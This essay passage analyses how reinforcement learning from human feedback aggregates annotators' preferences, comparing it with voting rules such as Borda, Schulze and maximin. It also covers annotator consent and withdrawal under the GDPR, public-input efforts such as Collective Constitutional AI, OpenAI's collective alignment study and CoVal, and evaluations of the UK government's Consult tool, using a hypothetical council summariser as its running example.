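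The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses for its elections, breaks the tie by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is that of its narrowest win. A's win over B has a strength of 67, while the only chain from B to A goes through D and has a strength of 65, so A ranks above B. A also ranks above D, because the chain from A through B to D has a strength of 67 and D's direct win over A has a strength of 65. The method elects any candidate that beats every other, and exact clones can't change the result, but it doesn't protect a minority that loses every contest.

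Nash learning drops the single score and instead trains the writing model to produce text that people would prefer to any rival model's output at least half the time. When one summary beats all the others, the trained model always writes that one. In the cycle above, it would write A 36% of the time, B 30% and D 34%. Halpern and colleagues regard this mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement. That makes sense for a chatbot that answers thousands of people, but it would be strange for a council, which needs one summary and would in effect be choosing it at random.

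Nash learning has the best guarantee for average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how many times higher the best achievable average satisfaction is than what a method achieves, in the worst case. When annotators choose decisively, this ratio for Nash learning is no more than about half the ratio for ordinary training. With the usual penalty for departing from the original model, ordinary training can do far worse, depending on how the developer picks the pairs of answers to compare. But average satisfaction can rise while a minority suffers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot slightly better for most of them and much worse for those who need the grants.

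Maximin welfare chooses the candidate that leaves the worst-off person or group as satisfied as possible. Applying it requires data on how strongly people feel. If A's supporters rate A at 8 out of 10 and B at 6, and B's supporters rate A at 2 and B at 8, maximin picks B. If A's supporters rate A at 9 and B at 3, and B's supporters rate A at 6 and B at 7, it picks A. Each person prefers the same candidate in both cases, so comparisons alone can't determine which one maximin picks. The rule can also let a few people with extreme ratings decide the outcome, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can manipulate a training method built on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a milder version, which maximises average satisfaction but caps the harm to any individual or group.

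Other methods keep the distribution of views. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each text, so that developers can recognize disagreement when the range is wide. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models that together reproduce the share of people preferring each candidate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled model predicted their choices correctly 46.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for separate models of three clusters of raters. The pooled model did worse than guessing, which suggests an unusually weak baseline, but it is plausible that separate models predict better. On Mill Road, separate models could produce both A and B, and the council could print both,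 but it would still have to choose a rule if it wanted only one.

Developers aren't stuck with Borda for technical reasons. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents training losses whose ideal results match several different voting rules.

### The objection that there is no ballot

Voters choose from a fixed list, whereas annotators compare two texts out of a practically unlimited number, and often nobody else sees the same two. The reward model must then score texts that nobody compared. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines such differences and how they affect well-known results about voting. A developer might conclude that a puzzle about three summaries has little to do with training on 50,000 comparisons scattered across many texts.

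Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) reply in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the reward model itself determines which texts count as separate candidates. It converts each text into a list of features, and two texts with identical features must get the same score. A model with few features might treat B and C as one candidate and lose the loading hours. A model with more features can separate them, but it also reveals more cycles that no set of scores can fit. For example, if two thirds of people prefer the first of three texts to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each text's score should exceed the next one's by about 0.69. The differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08. In experiments on synthetic data and real preferences, including preferences about sushi, the total error was often lowest with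 an intermediate number of features.

Aggregation still happens when the data are sparse. Suppose one randomly chosen annotator judges each pair of Mill Road summaries. The labels then have a 36% chance of ranking A first, a 40% chance of ranking B first, and a 24% chance of forming a cycle. A reward model trained on many such consultations can't memorise each set of labels, so it averages over them, which again produces something like a Borda count.

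The theorem is an idealisation, as the objection says, and nobody can say precisely which rule a particular reward model ends up applying. This makes it hard for the developer to explain how conflicting answers were combined, whereas a council can tell the shopkeepers how it counts votes.

### Why no rule satisfies everyone

Switching rules solves one problem and creates another, and this isn't for lack of ingenuity. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more candidates, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

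- accept any rankings people might have
- rank A above B whenever everyone does
- decide between A and B using only people's preferences between those two
- avoid letting one person dictate the result

Borda breaks the third condition on Mill Road, where the ranking of A against B depends on C. Copeland breaks it in other cases. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights to training on human feedback. Sen showed that no rule can accept all preferences, respect unanimous ones, and give two people the final say over even one matter each. If two shopkeepers may each decide how the summary quotes their own letter, some set of preferences will lead to a summary that everyone likes less than another possible one.

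Some rules are still better than others, despite these theorems. Ordinary pooled training is hard to defend for a public tool, because an accidental paraphrase can overturn a majority and hardly anyone would notice. Majority rule is easier to explain, but it needs separate protection for minorities, such as a fixed place in the summary for practical harms. Choosing which condition to give up is a political decision, so the council should make or at least approve it.

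The council may also find that the choice of rule doesn't matter much. If A wins under Borda, Copeland and maximin, nobody has grounds to complain about which one was used. To check this, the developer has to combine the same answers under several rules, which many datasets don't allow.

### The records that another rule would need

If the developer publishes only the Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for A, B and C, readers can't tell whether a majority prefers A or B. The scores could come from the Mill Road annotators, 60% of whom prefer A to B, or from a group in which 30% prefer A to B, 90% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C.

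| What the dataset keeps | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Average scores only | Repeat the developer's ranking |
| Every individual label, on pairs that several people judged | Apply Borda, Copeland, Schulze or Nash learning |
| The same labels, with a code for each annotator | Also apply the median method or random dictatorship, compare groups, and look for people who always lose |
| Ratings of strength as well as choices | Also estimate maximin welfare |
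| All candidates shown, and how the developer generated and paired them | Look for clones and test what happens without them |

Without annotator codes, no one can tell from a dataset whether the same people were outvoted each time. Suppose fifty pairs of summaries each split the annotators 60 to 40. If the same 40 people lost every time, they would have a serious complaint against the tool, whereas losses that fell on different people each time would be ordinary politics.

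Each annotator also has to judge more than one pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that with a single comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong and opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, which makes it possible to apply rules that protect the worst off.

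Few public datasets both identify annotators and have several of them judge each item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare the preferences of experts and crowdworkers, and found two well-known datasets unusable for this purpose. PRISM records individual annotators, but no two of them rated the same item. HelpSteer2 provides averaged scores with no annotator identities. A third dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Four labels per comparison are enough to show that people disagree, but can't distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one.

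A hundred judgements of one pair could instead have covered a hundred pairs, but only part of a dataset needs this overlap. A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons could use 1,800 to have 100 people judge each of the 18 pairs in six sets of three summaries. For each pair, the share of people preferring one summary would have a standard error of about five percentage points. If the Borda winner and the majority's favourite differed in two of the six sets, the council would know it had to choose a rule before the developer trained the summariser.

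## What annotators and contributors consent to

Keeping a code for each annotator lets a council see whether the same people lose every time, but it also gives the developer a record of what each person chose. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting for annotators' biases, recommends treating both the codes and any estimate of a person's bias as personal data. People should know what they are agreeing to before they supply such data.

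### What an annotator needs to know

Informed consent is agreement from someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". People must actively show that they agree, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. They must also know at least who will use their data and for what purposes.

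An annotator for a tool like the Mill Road summariser would need to know four things. PRISM is a useful comparison because Kirk and colleagues published their whole consent form.

| What the annotator needs to know | What PRISM's researchers told participants | What the Mill Road developer could tell annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answers train a model | The researchers would analyse the answers to learn about people's preferences | "We will use your choices to train a model that summarises letters to councils." |
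| Whether the model may inform public decisions | Nothing | "Councillors may read its summaries before they vote." |
| Who may reuse the data | The researchers would publish the answers, without names, for future research | "Other councils may use your choices for the same purpose. Anyone else must ask you first." |
| Whether withdrawal is possible | Yes, for 14 days after submitting | "You can withdraw until training starts on 1 March. After that we can delete your answers, but the model will keep what it learned until we next retrain it." |

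Kirk and colleagues weren't building a tool for public decisions, so they had no reason to mention them. The first row is harder to defend, because they didn't mention training even though PRISM's terms of use allow others to develop AI with the data. Both the sortition experiment and PRISM-X trained models on it. The licence also lets companies use what participants wrote, though it restricts the chatbots' answers to non-commercial use. In the researchers' defence, the GDPR recognises that scientists often can't specify every purpose in advance, and it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Someone who has spent an hour rating chatbots might also guess that the ratings will train one, but one more sentence on the consent form would have told them.

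Some annotators don't know they are annotating. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen that asks a ChatGPT user to choose between two answers, and presumes that the choice will help train a future reward model. A user who picks one to continue the conversation has probably not considered that a ministry might build a consultation tool on the resulting model.

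Annotators who are told that their choices work like votes on public decisions may answer tactically. The developer can reduce this risk by describing the kind of decision without saying which decision comes next. Annotators who aren't told might give more honest comparisons, but some of them would have refused to take part if they had known.

### Supplying data and being bound by a decision

Annotator 17 can consent to supplying data, but can't consent on the six shopkeepers' behalf to a decision that binds them. Even if 10,000 freelancers sign perfect consent forms, the developer only has permission to use those freelancers' own answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone merely by being an annotator. A group might have some if it were randomly chosen and representative, and if the developer agreed to follow its judgements. Even then,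 as the paper concedes, only the developer has consented to the group's authority, and nobody voted for it. Defendants don't consent to their jurors either, but juries exist under laws that citizens can change. A company's panel has no such backing unless a public body provides it.

Public approval can't replace annotators' consent either. An elected council can approve the summariser in a public vote, which gives the shopkeepers a reason to accept it, but the vote doesn't mean the annotators agreed to anything.

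Developers have a motive to present paid annotation as public approval, for example by saying "a thousand people chose this style of summary." *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns that a developer could present annotators' judgements as independent while still controlling them, and so appear to shift responsibility for any harm. It also contrasts asking annotators which text best fits company policy with asking them to judge as representatives of their community. Annotators who answered the question about company policy have not agreed to represent their community.

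### Old comments as training data

Reusing old comments is a harder case, because the people who wrote them never agreed to their use in training a model. Suppose the council has kept 8,000 comments from fifteen years of consultations, each with a summary by one of its officers. A developer has a language model write a second summary of each comment, marks the officer's version as the better one, and gets 8,000 comparisons without paying any annotators. The University of Liverpool used a similar archive from Cambridge to train PlanAI's model, though not necessarily in this way.

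There is a good case for reusing the comments. The council published them at the time, the people who wrote them wanted to influence the council, and better summaries would help future commenters.

People who comment on a council's proposals want to influence particular decisions. A shopkeeper might have written in 2014 that new parking charges would ruin her, and mentioned her husband's stroke to explain why she couldn't carry the stock from further away. An officer might have summarised this as "one objection on commercial grounds". She was trying to stop the charges, but a model trained on her letter and that summary learns to leave out the practical problem when it shortens letters like hers. If the officer treated her comment badly, reuse makes that treatment the standard for everyone who writes later. By letting the council publish her letter, she invited people to read it and argue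 with it, but she did not obviously agree to its use in training a model.

The council could avoid part of the problem by discarding the officers' summaries and paying annotators to compare new ones. Training on her letter would then no longer teach the model to repeat an old mistake, but she still wouldn't have agreed to the letter's use.

### What the law allows

EU law would apply if Mill Road were in Cork. (British councils follow the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which protects political opinions in the same words.) The council would struggle to find everyone who wrote in, so it would probably rely on its public duties and not on consent. Unless a specific law authorises the reuse, the GDPR then requires the new purpose to be compatible with the old one. The council has to consider at least five things:

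| Factor | The shopkeeper's letter |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern consultations, but one was about parking and the other is about building a tool |
| Context | She wrote to a council that she expected to read her letter, and in 2014 few people expected to train a language model |
| Nature of the data | The letter describes her husband's health and may reveal her politics |
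| Consequences for her | Probably slight, unless the model repeats details from the letter |
| Safeguards | The council can remove names and other identifying details first |

A careful council could probably pass this test for letters without personal details. Scientific research counts as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, so a university studying summarisation would find the test easier to pass than a council that only wanted a working tool.

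The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal political opinions or concern someone's health, unless an exception applies. A complaint about parking charges may not count as a political opinion, but an attack on the governing party's transport policy surely would. The exceptions include explicit consent, certain uses in the public interest that a law provides for, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The last exception may not cover the archive. If a resident sends a letter to the council and the council puts it online, she has not obviously made it public herself, and she certainly can't have done so on her husband's behalf if the letter mentions him.

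The council must also tell people about the new purpose before it starts using their letters for it. Because the council collected the letters directly from them, the GDPR does not exempt it from this duty, even if informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. An outside firm that obtained the letters from the council for its own use could claim that exemption. People may object, and the council must then stop using their letters unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

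Printing "by responding you agree to AI training" at the bottom of future consultation forms is unlikely to count as consent. Under the GDPR, consent is unlikely to be freely given when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority, and is presumed not to be if people can't agree to different uses separately. Someone who objects to a building next door can't take the objection to a different council. A separate tick box would be better. Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising, and about 5% did, which suggests that councils can manage such choices.

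The EU may loosen its rules for companies. In October 2026 member states agreed on a position for amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the change would expressly let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this argument, but its legality has been disputed. The privacy campaigners noyb say in *AI* that the change would create "massive loopholes". It isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Under the current GDPR, public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when carrying out their tasks, so the change would probably matter more to the companies whose models councils use than to the councils themselves.

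The EU's AI Act deals more with the quality of training data than with consent. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires developers to keep track of where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Developers must also check for biases and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but a tool that summarises consultation replies is not obviously on it. According to KIberblick, a change postponing deadlines in the Act has been in force since July 2026. A council that doesn't want to wait could write Article 10's requirements into its contract with the developer.

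### Asking an assembly

When a council can't ask everyone whose data it wants, it could ask a sample of them to decide together. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes this under the name "collective consent", after setting out several problems with asking each person to click "accept":

- Few people read the notices, which are long and often designed to steer them towards agreeing.
- Some people, such as young children or those who don't know the language, can't give informed consent this way.
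- One person's data often describe somebody else, as the shopkeeper's letter describes her husband.
- Organisations often can't trace people years later to ask about a new use.
- One person's refusal does nothing to change the practice.

Most of these problems are much smaller for paid annotators. They read one form before an hour's work, and the developer can usually reach them again through the platform. Individual consent therefore still makes sense for them, and the assembly is more useful for the archive. For the old comments it would work roughly like this:

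1. The council submits a written request that explains which comments it wants to use, why, and what effects this might have.
2. A neutral organiser, such as the data protection regulator, selects members by lottery. It balances them on demographics and perhaps on their attitudes to privacy, and would probably include both people who have sent in comments and people who haven't.
3. The members hear from the council, the developer and independent experts in law and technology, and question them.
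4. They discuss the request in small groups and together, and can negotiate its terms.
5. They accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions, for example that the developer removes names and never sells the data. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.
6. The council follows the recommendation or explains publicly why it won't. If the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with new members reconsiders.

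The proposal includes a similar case, in which platforms want to sell users' old photos to a company training an image generator. The researchers imagine an assembly that refuses, because people who agreed to share data with "third parties" couldn't have foreseen this use. The argument is good, but a real assembly might be more lenient with a council that wants to write better summaries.

A majority may consent on behalf of a minority that has more to lose. Suppose 6% of the town's residents are disabled, and their old letters often describe their health. In an assembly of 100 they would have six seats. If all six objected and everyone else agreed, the request would pass with 94%. A threshold of 75% protects only minorities that can get more than a quarter of the members to object. It also means that a 60–40 split produces no recommendation either way, so whoever set the default has made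 the decision.

*From Clicks to Consensus* acknowledges that collective decisions can erode individual choice, and suggests separate assemblies for particular groups and an individual right to opt out. A separate assembly would help the disabled residents if the organiser thought to hold one for them, and the right to opt out would help people who hear about the decision and whose letters the council can find. The town could also set a limit that no vote can override, such as a ban on training with letters that describe someone's health.

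An assembly's approval also wouldn't legally count as the shopkeeper's consent, because consent under the GDPR is individual. The proposal suggests using assemblies' conclusions as codes of conduct, or as default settings that individuals can change. That seems right, because an assembly's approval is more like a law than an individual's signature. It could give residents a reason to accept how the council uses the archive, but the shopkeeper's silence still wouldn't count as agreement.

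### Pay and the freedom to refuse

Whether annotators agree freely depends partly on money. OpenAI pays ChatGPT users nothing for choosing between two answers. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour in late 2023, when Britain's minimum wage for people aged 23 and over was £10.42. Study participants aren't usually employees, and £9 buys more in some of the 38 countries where PRISM's participants lived. But Bakker and colleagues had paid £15 an hour, and matching that rate would have cost PRISM about £10,500 more for 1,500 people who took 70 minutes each.

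Low pay alone doesn't make consent involuntary. Someone with other work can turn down £9, and many of PRISM's participants said they enjoyed the task or learned from it. The concern is about people who can't afford to refuse. Higher pay might make refusing even harder for them, but lower pay would do little to make their choice freer.

A developer can do more good by letting participants stop without losing pay for the time they have worked. PRISM's participants could leave at any time, but they got nothing for a stage they hadn't finished. Someone upset by a conversation fifty minutes into a stage would have lost about £7.50 by leaving. Paying for that time would remove the pressure to stay, and would probably prevent some careless answers from people who continue only for the money.

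Good pay doesn't give annotators a say in what happens to their data. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participation in PRISM was "thin", because they could ask participants for their views but couldn't give them power over the models companies release.

### Withdrawing after training

The GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so its effect depends on where the data have already been shared or used.

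| Where an annotator's choices have gone | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own file | Delete them | Nothing |
| A published dataset | Delete them and tell others who hold copies | Copies that nobody can trace |
| The reward model | Retrain it without them | Nothing, once retrained |
| A writing model trained with that reward model | Retrain that too | Nothing, but at a higher cost |
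| A decision the council has made | Nothing | The decision |

Even the first row assumes that the developer can find which answers belong to the person withdrawing. PRISM's form gave participants 14 days to withdraw, but its data terms allow anyone to have their entries removed later on request, within 30 days of verifying their identity. If a developer deletes the link between names and answers to protect annotators' privacy, annotators can no longer withdraw their answers. The GDPR generally allows this if the developer can show that it can no longer identify them. Annotators should know in advance when the link will be deleted.

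Whether people have any legal claim over the trained model depends on what it retains. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a joint view from European data protection regulators, says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract or obtain people's data from it is insignificant. A reward model trained on choices between A and B may well meet that test. A writing model trained on the shopkeeper's letter might not, since it could repeat the part about the stroke.

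If the model really is anonymous, the EDPB considers its later use potentially lawful even if the training wasn't. If it isn't, regulators decide case by case, and an organisation that deploys someone else's model should first check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. Regulators can order developers to delete a training dataset or even the model, as *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains. These powers help people whose data a developer used unlawfully more than annotators who change their minds.

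One withdrawal would rarely change how a model behaves, because a single participant is less than 0.1% of a dataset the size of PRISM. But if many people from one group withdrew, say 40 of the 50 annotators over 65, a retrained model would have much less evidence about what older people prefer, and the 10 who stayed might get worse summaries. The developer would need to recruit replacements before retraining.

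Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains. A developer can also plan for withdrawals from the start. For example, it could divide the annotators into ten groups, train a small reward model on each group's data, and average the models' scores. When someone withdraws, only one of the ten needs retraining. If the tool uses the reward models only to pick the best of several drafts, the model that writes the drafts isn't trained on the annotators' choices, so it doesn't need retraining.

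## Who decides what is done with the answers

Even when annotators can withdraw their answers, the developer alone decides which of the remaining answers to drop, how to build a model from the rest, and where to use it. In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give people. She classed consultation as a form of "tokenism" because it lets people speak without any assurance that anyone will act on what they say. By that standard, the people who contribute to almost any preference dataset are consulted at best.

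Giving annotators full control wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody on Mill Road elected them. A more modest aim is to make whoever uses the answers answerable for that use, both to the annotators and to the people a decision binds. This takes four things:

| Requirement | What it would mean on Mill Road |
|---|---|
| Published data | Anyone can download the annotators' choices, without names, and the summaries they chose between |
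| A traceable path from answers to behaviour | A shopkeeper can find out that the tool writes "divided" for splits like 26 to 14 because most annotators preferred it |
| A check by participants | Annotators see the rules that the developer drew from their choices, and can say that they meant something else |
| Reasons for rejecting proposals | Annotators ask the tool to quote every letter in full, and the council explains that this would expose people's health problems |

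### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, which produces preference data without human annotators. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tried letting the public write the principles. People can dispute a principle written in plain English much more easily than ten thousand choices of A or B.

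A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools couldn't balance the sample on race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that leaves 42% who hadn't, and chatbots may affect them too.

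Participants knew that their input would become rules for training a chatbot, which is more than PRISM's participants knew. On a modified version of Polis, they could add statements of their own only after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues then had to make a series of choices:

1. They had started the discussion with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.
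2. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For instance, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution wouldn't enable the model to report anything.
3. They scored each statement for agreement across the two groups that Polis had found, by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
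4. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cut-off score of 0.723 excluded more than half of the 275 statements. If both groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach that score. A statement that 95% of one group and 60% of the other support scores only 0.57 and fails, although it has a majority in both. The rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favours principles that hardly anyone disputes. The researchers admit that there was no correct number of statements to include. They chose 95 to make the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail,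 so some of the excluded statements would have got in if Anthropic's constitution had been longer.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using Anthropic's and the other the public's. The constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test of social stereotypes, and the two models scored almost the same in language and maths. Human raters found them equally helpful but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

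A model's resemblance to the public is a poor measure of whether it does what the public asked, because people may not want an AI to share their opinions. On political survey questions, the public's model resembled Americans less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often gave no opinion. That would be consistent with the participants' request for an AI that was "as unbiased and objective as possible".

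The researchers published the votes and the code they used to create the constitution, so a participant can trace a statement as far as the constitution. Its effect on the model is harder to trace, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. Bias against disabled people fell, as the accessibility principle would suggest, but so did every other kind of bias on the test. Where principles conflicted, the model made the trade-off. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public's principles only supplemented the usual annotators' feedback.

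Participants had no chance to approve the finished constitution. A participant might have objected that merging her statement with two others had changed its meaning, or that her most important principle now counted no more than a demand for friendliness.

### OpenAI asks about its own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examined where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, the company's existing rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, which excluded many people in countries such as Mexico, Chile and Japan.

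Each participant read between five and 20 invented requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The researchers had generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal answer, so the participants had more of a choice than annotators usually get. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read. Its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

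OpenAI concludes that people largely agree with the rules in its Model Spec, but it acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. The model might therefore have agreed with people fairly often without reading the Model Spec. A simple control would be to have it rank the answers again without the document. If agreement fell only from 80% to 78%, the original result would be very weak evidence that people agree with the rules.

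The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the model missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

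OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others, and setting the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Public input was also less likely to change rules that had higher authority in the Model Spec. The company gave a sensible reason for caution, which was that participants had judged single answers without considering, for example, what might happen if a chatbot could produce targeted political persuasion for millions of people. A company should refuse some popular proposals. But OpenAI's own researchers had decided what participants would see, so the same limitation is also a reason to give participants more information and ask them again.

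OpenAI didn't show the participants its final proposals, and admits that it may have misunderstood what they wanted. It could have asked them, since 685 of them returned for a later study to rank new answers, and one more page listing the proposed changes would have taken a few minutes. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations because people may find so many automated steps hard to interpret. But participants wouldn't need to understand every step to say whether a proposal misrepresented their views.

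### Fifteen criteria or four

The same participants had also said what they wanted from a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria as a dataset in *CoVal*. For each request, a participant rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add others. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

They released two versions. CoVal-full keeps about 15 criteria per request, including ones that contradict each other. For CoVal-core, language models merged similar criteria and picked up to four that had high ratings and were compatible, with some human review. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The table shows what happened to some of the criteria:

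| Criterion in CoVal-full | In CoVal-core? |
|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks of discrimination | Yes |
| Avoid endorsing sexist stereotypes | Yes, strengthened to challenging them |
| Point out the business advantages of women leaders | Yes |
| Don't encourage advertising for men only | Yes |
| State a clear moral objection | No |
| Keep a neutral tone, without scolding | No |

The moral objection and the neutral tone both had positive ratings, but they conflict, and CoVal-core includes neither. A chatbot trained only on the four remaining criteria would learn to say that discrimination is legally risky, based on a stereotype and bad for business, but not that it is wrong. Perhaps no participant wanted that combination.

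Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. In their main test, 982 people, including 685 returning participants, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests, and CoVal-core seemed to do as well as CoVal-full. With either version, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. CoVal-full matched the group's average ranking for 75% of pairs, and CoVal-core for 76%, but an average ranking can't show what dissenters lost. The new answers were also all versions of the one that the original participants had liked best, so people who had wanted something quite different still couldn't choose it.

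CoVal-full isn't neutral either. To score an answer, the researchers weight each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One strong supporter can therefore count for almost as much as 16 moderate ones. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 gets a weight of 10, while one that a participant wrote and rated at 9, and that no other participant saw, gets a weight of 9.

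Anyone who dislikes this can change the formula, because the ratings are public. Readers can also use the criteria to see why one model scores higher than another. In one request, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the chat version of GPT-5, partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote this can remove the criterion and recalculate the scores. A dataset that only records which answer people preferred doesn't allow that. However, Hitzig and colleagues offer CoVal mainly for research and diagnosis, and participants can't tell from it whether their criteria changed any model OpenAI released.

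A developer who needs a short list of rules for Mill Road should also publish the full list, with the number of annotators who supported each dropped rule. If the short list has four rules and loading hours ranked fifth, the shopkeepers could then see that their rule was considered and left out.

### How officials checked Consult

Consult, the British government's tool for sorting consultation responses, affects decisions that bind people more directly. It has no preference dataset of its own, so the people with an obvious interest in how it works are those whose responses it sorts. The government's Incubator for AI, which built Consult, has published unusually detailed evaluations for software of this kind.

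*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live use of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Four officials reviewed the list of themes, and six checked which themes Consult had assigned to each response. Each response had one reviewer, who took a median of 23 seconds and could change the themes by ticking boxes. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means the tool and the reviewer assigned exactly the same themes and every missing or extra theme lowers the score.

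The evaluation says that the corrections made little difference to the ranking of themes, which matters most to policymakers. In its example question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three themes as unchanged, which is true only if their order is ignored. An official who relied on Consult's count would have told ministers the wrong main theme. The evaluation replaces the themes' names with letters, so outsiders can't judge how serious that error would have been.

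Consult was also poor at identifying points missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times, sometimes by mistake but sometimes because a response raised an important point that no theme covered. Most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced and then condensed. As with CoVal-core, the shortening removed points that people had made and the software had recorded.

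For a consultation on disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that agreement between the tool, Consult, and reviewers (73%) was higher than agreement between reviewers (65%), which it treats as the standard the tool has to meet. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own decisions, which makes the standard very easy to meet. If each reviewer changed a quarter of the answers, independently of the others and never in the same way, Consult would agree with each reviewer 75% of the time. Two reviewers would agree only when both left an answer alone, which would happen 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Consult's agreement with reviewers would be higher however good or bad its themes were.

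The Department for Transport tested its own tool both ways, although on different questions:

| Tool and test | Did people see the tool's themes first? | F1, tool against person | F1, person against person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport department's tool, live use | Yes | 0.93 | – |
| Transport department's tool, independent test | No | 0.75 | – |

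An early test measured Consult and two policy advisers against a senior colleague, whose answers served as the standard. According to DSIT, Consult chose the same themes as the senior colleague 62% of the time, and the advisers did so 70 to 73% of the time. The tool has changed since then, but this test is harder, and Consult did less well on it.

The UK government uses an even easier comparison in its press release on the water industry review. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But a tool that agreed with each group 55% of the time, independently, would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time. The F1 scores in the same release are a fairer comparison, and they still favour Consult, with 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 for the expert groups.

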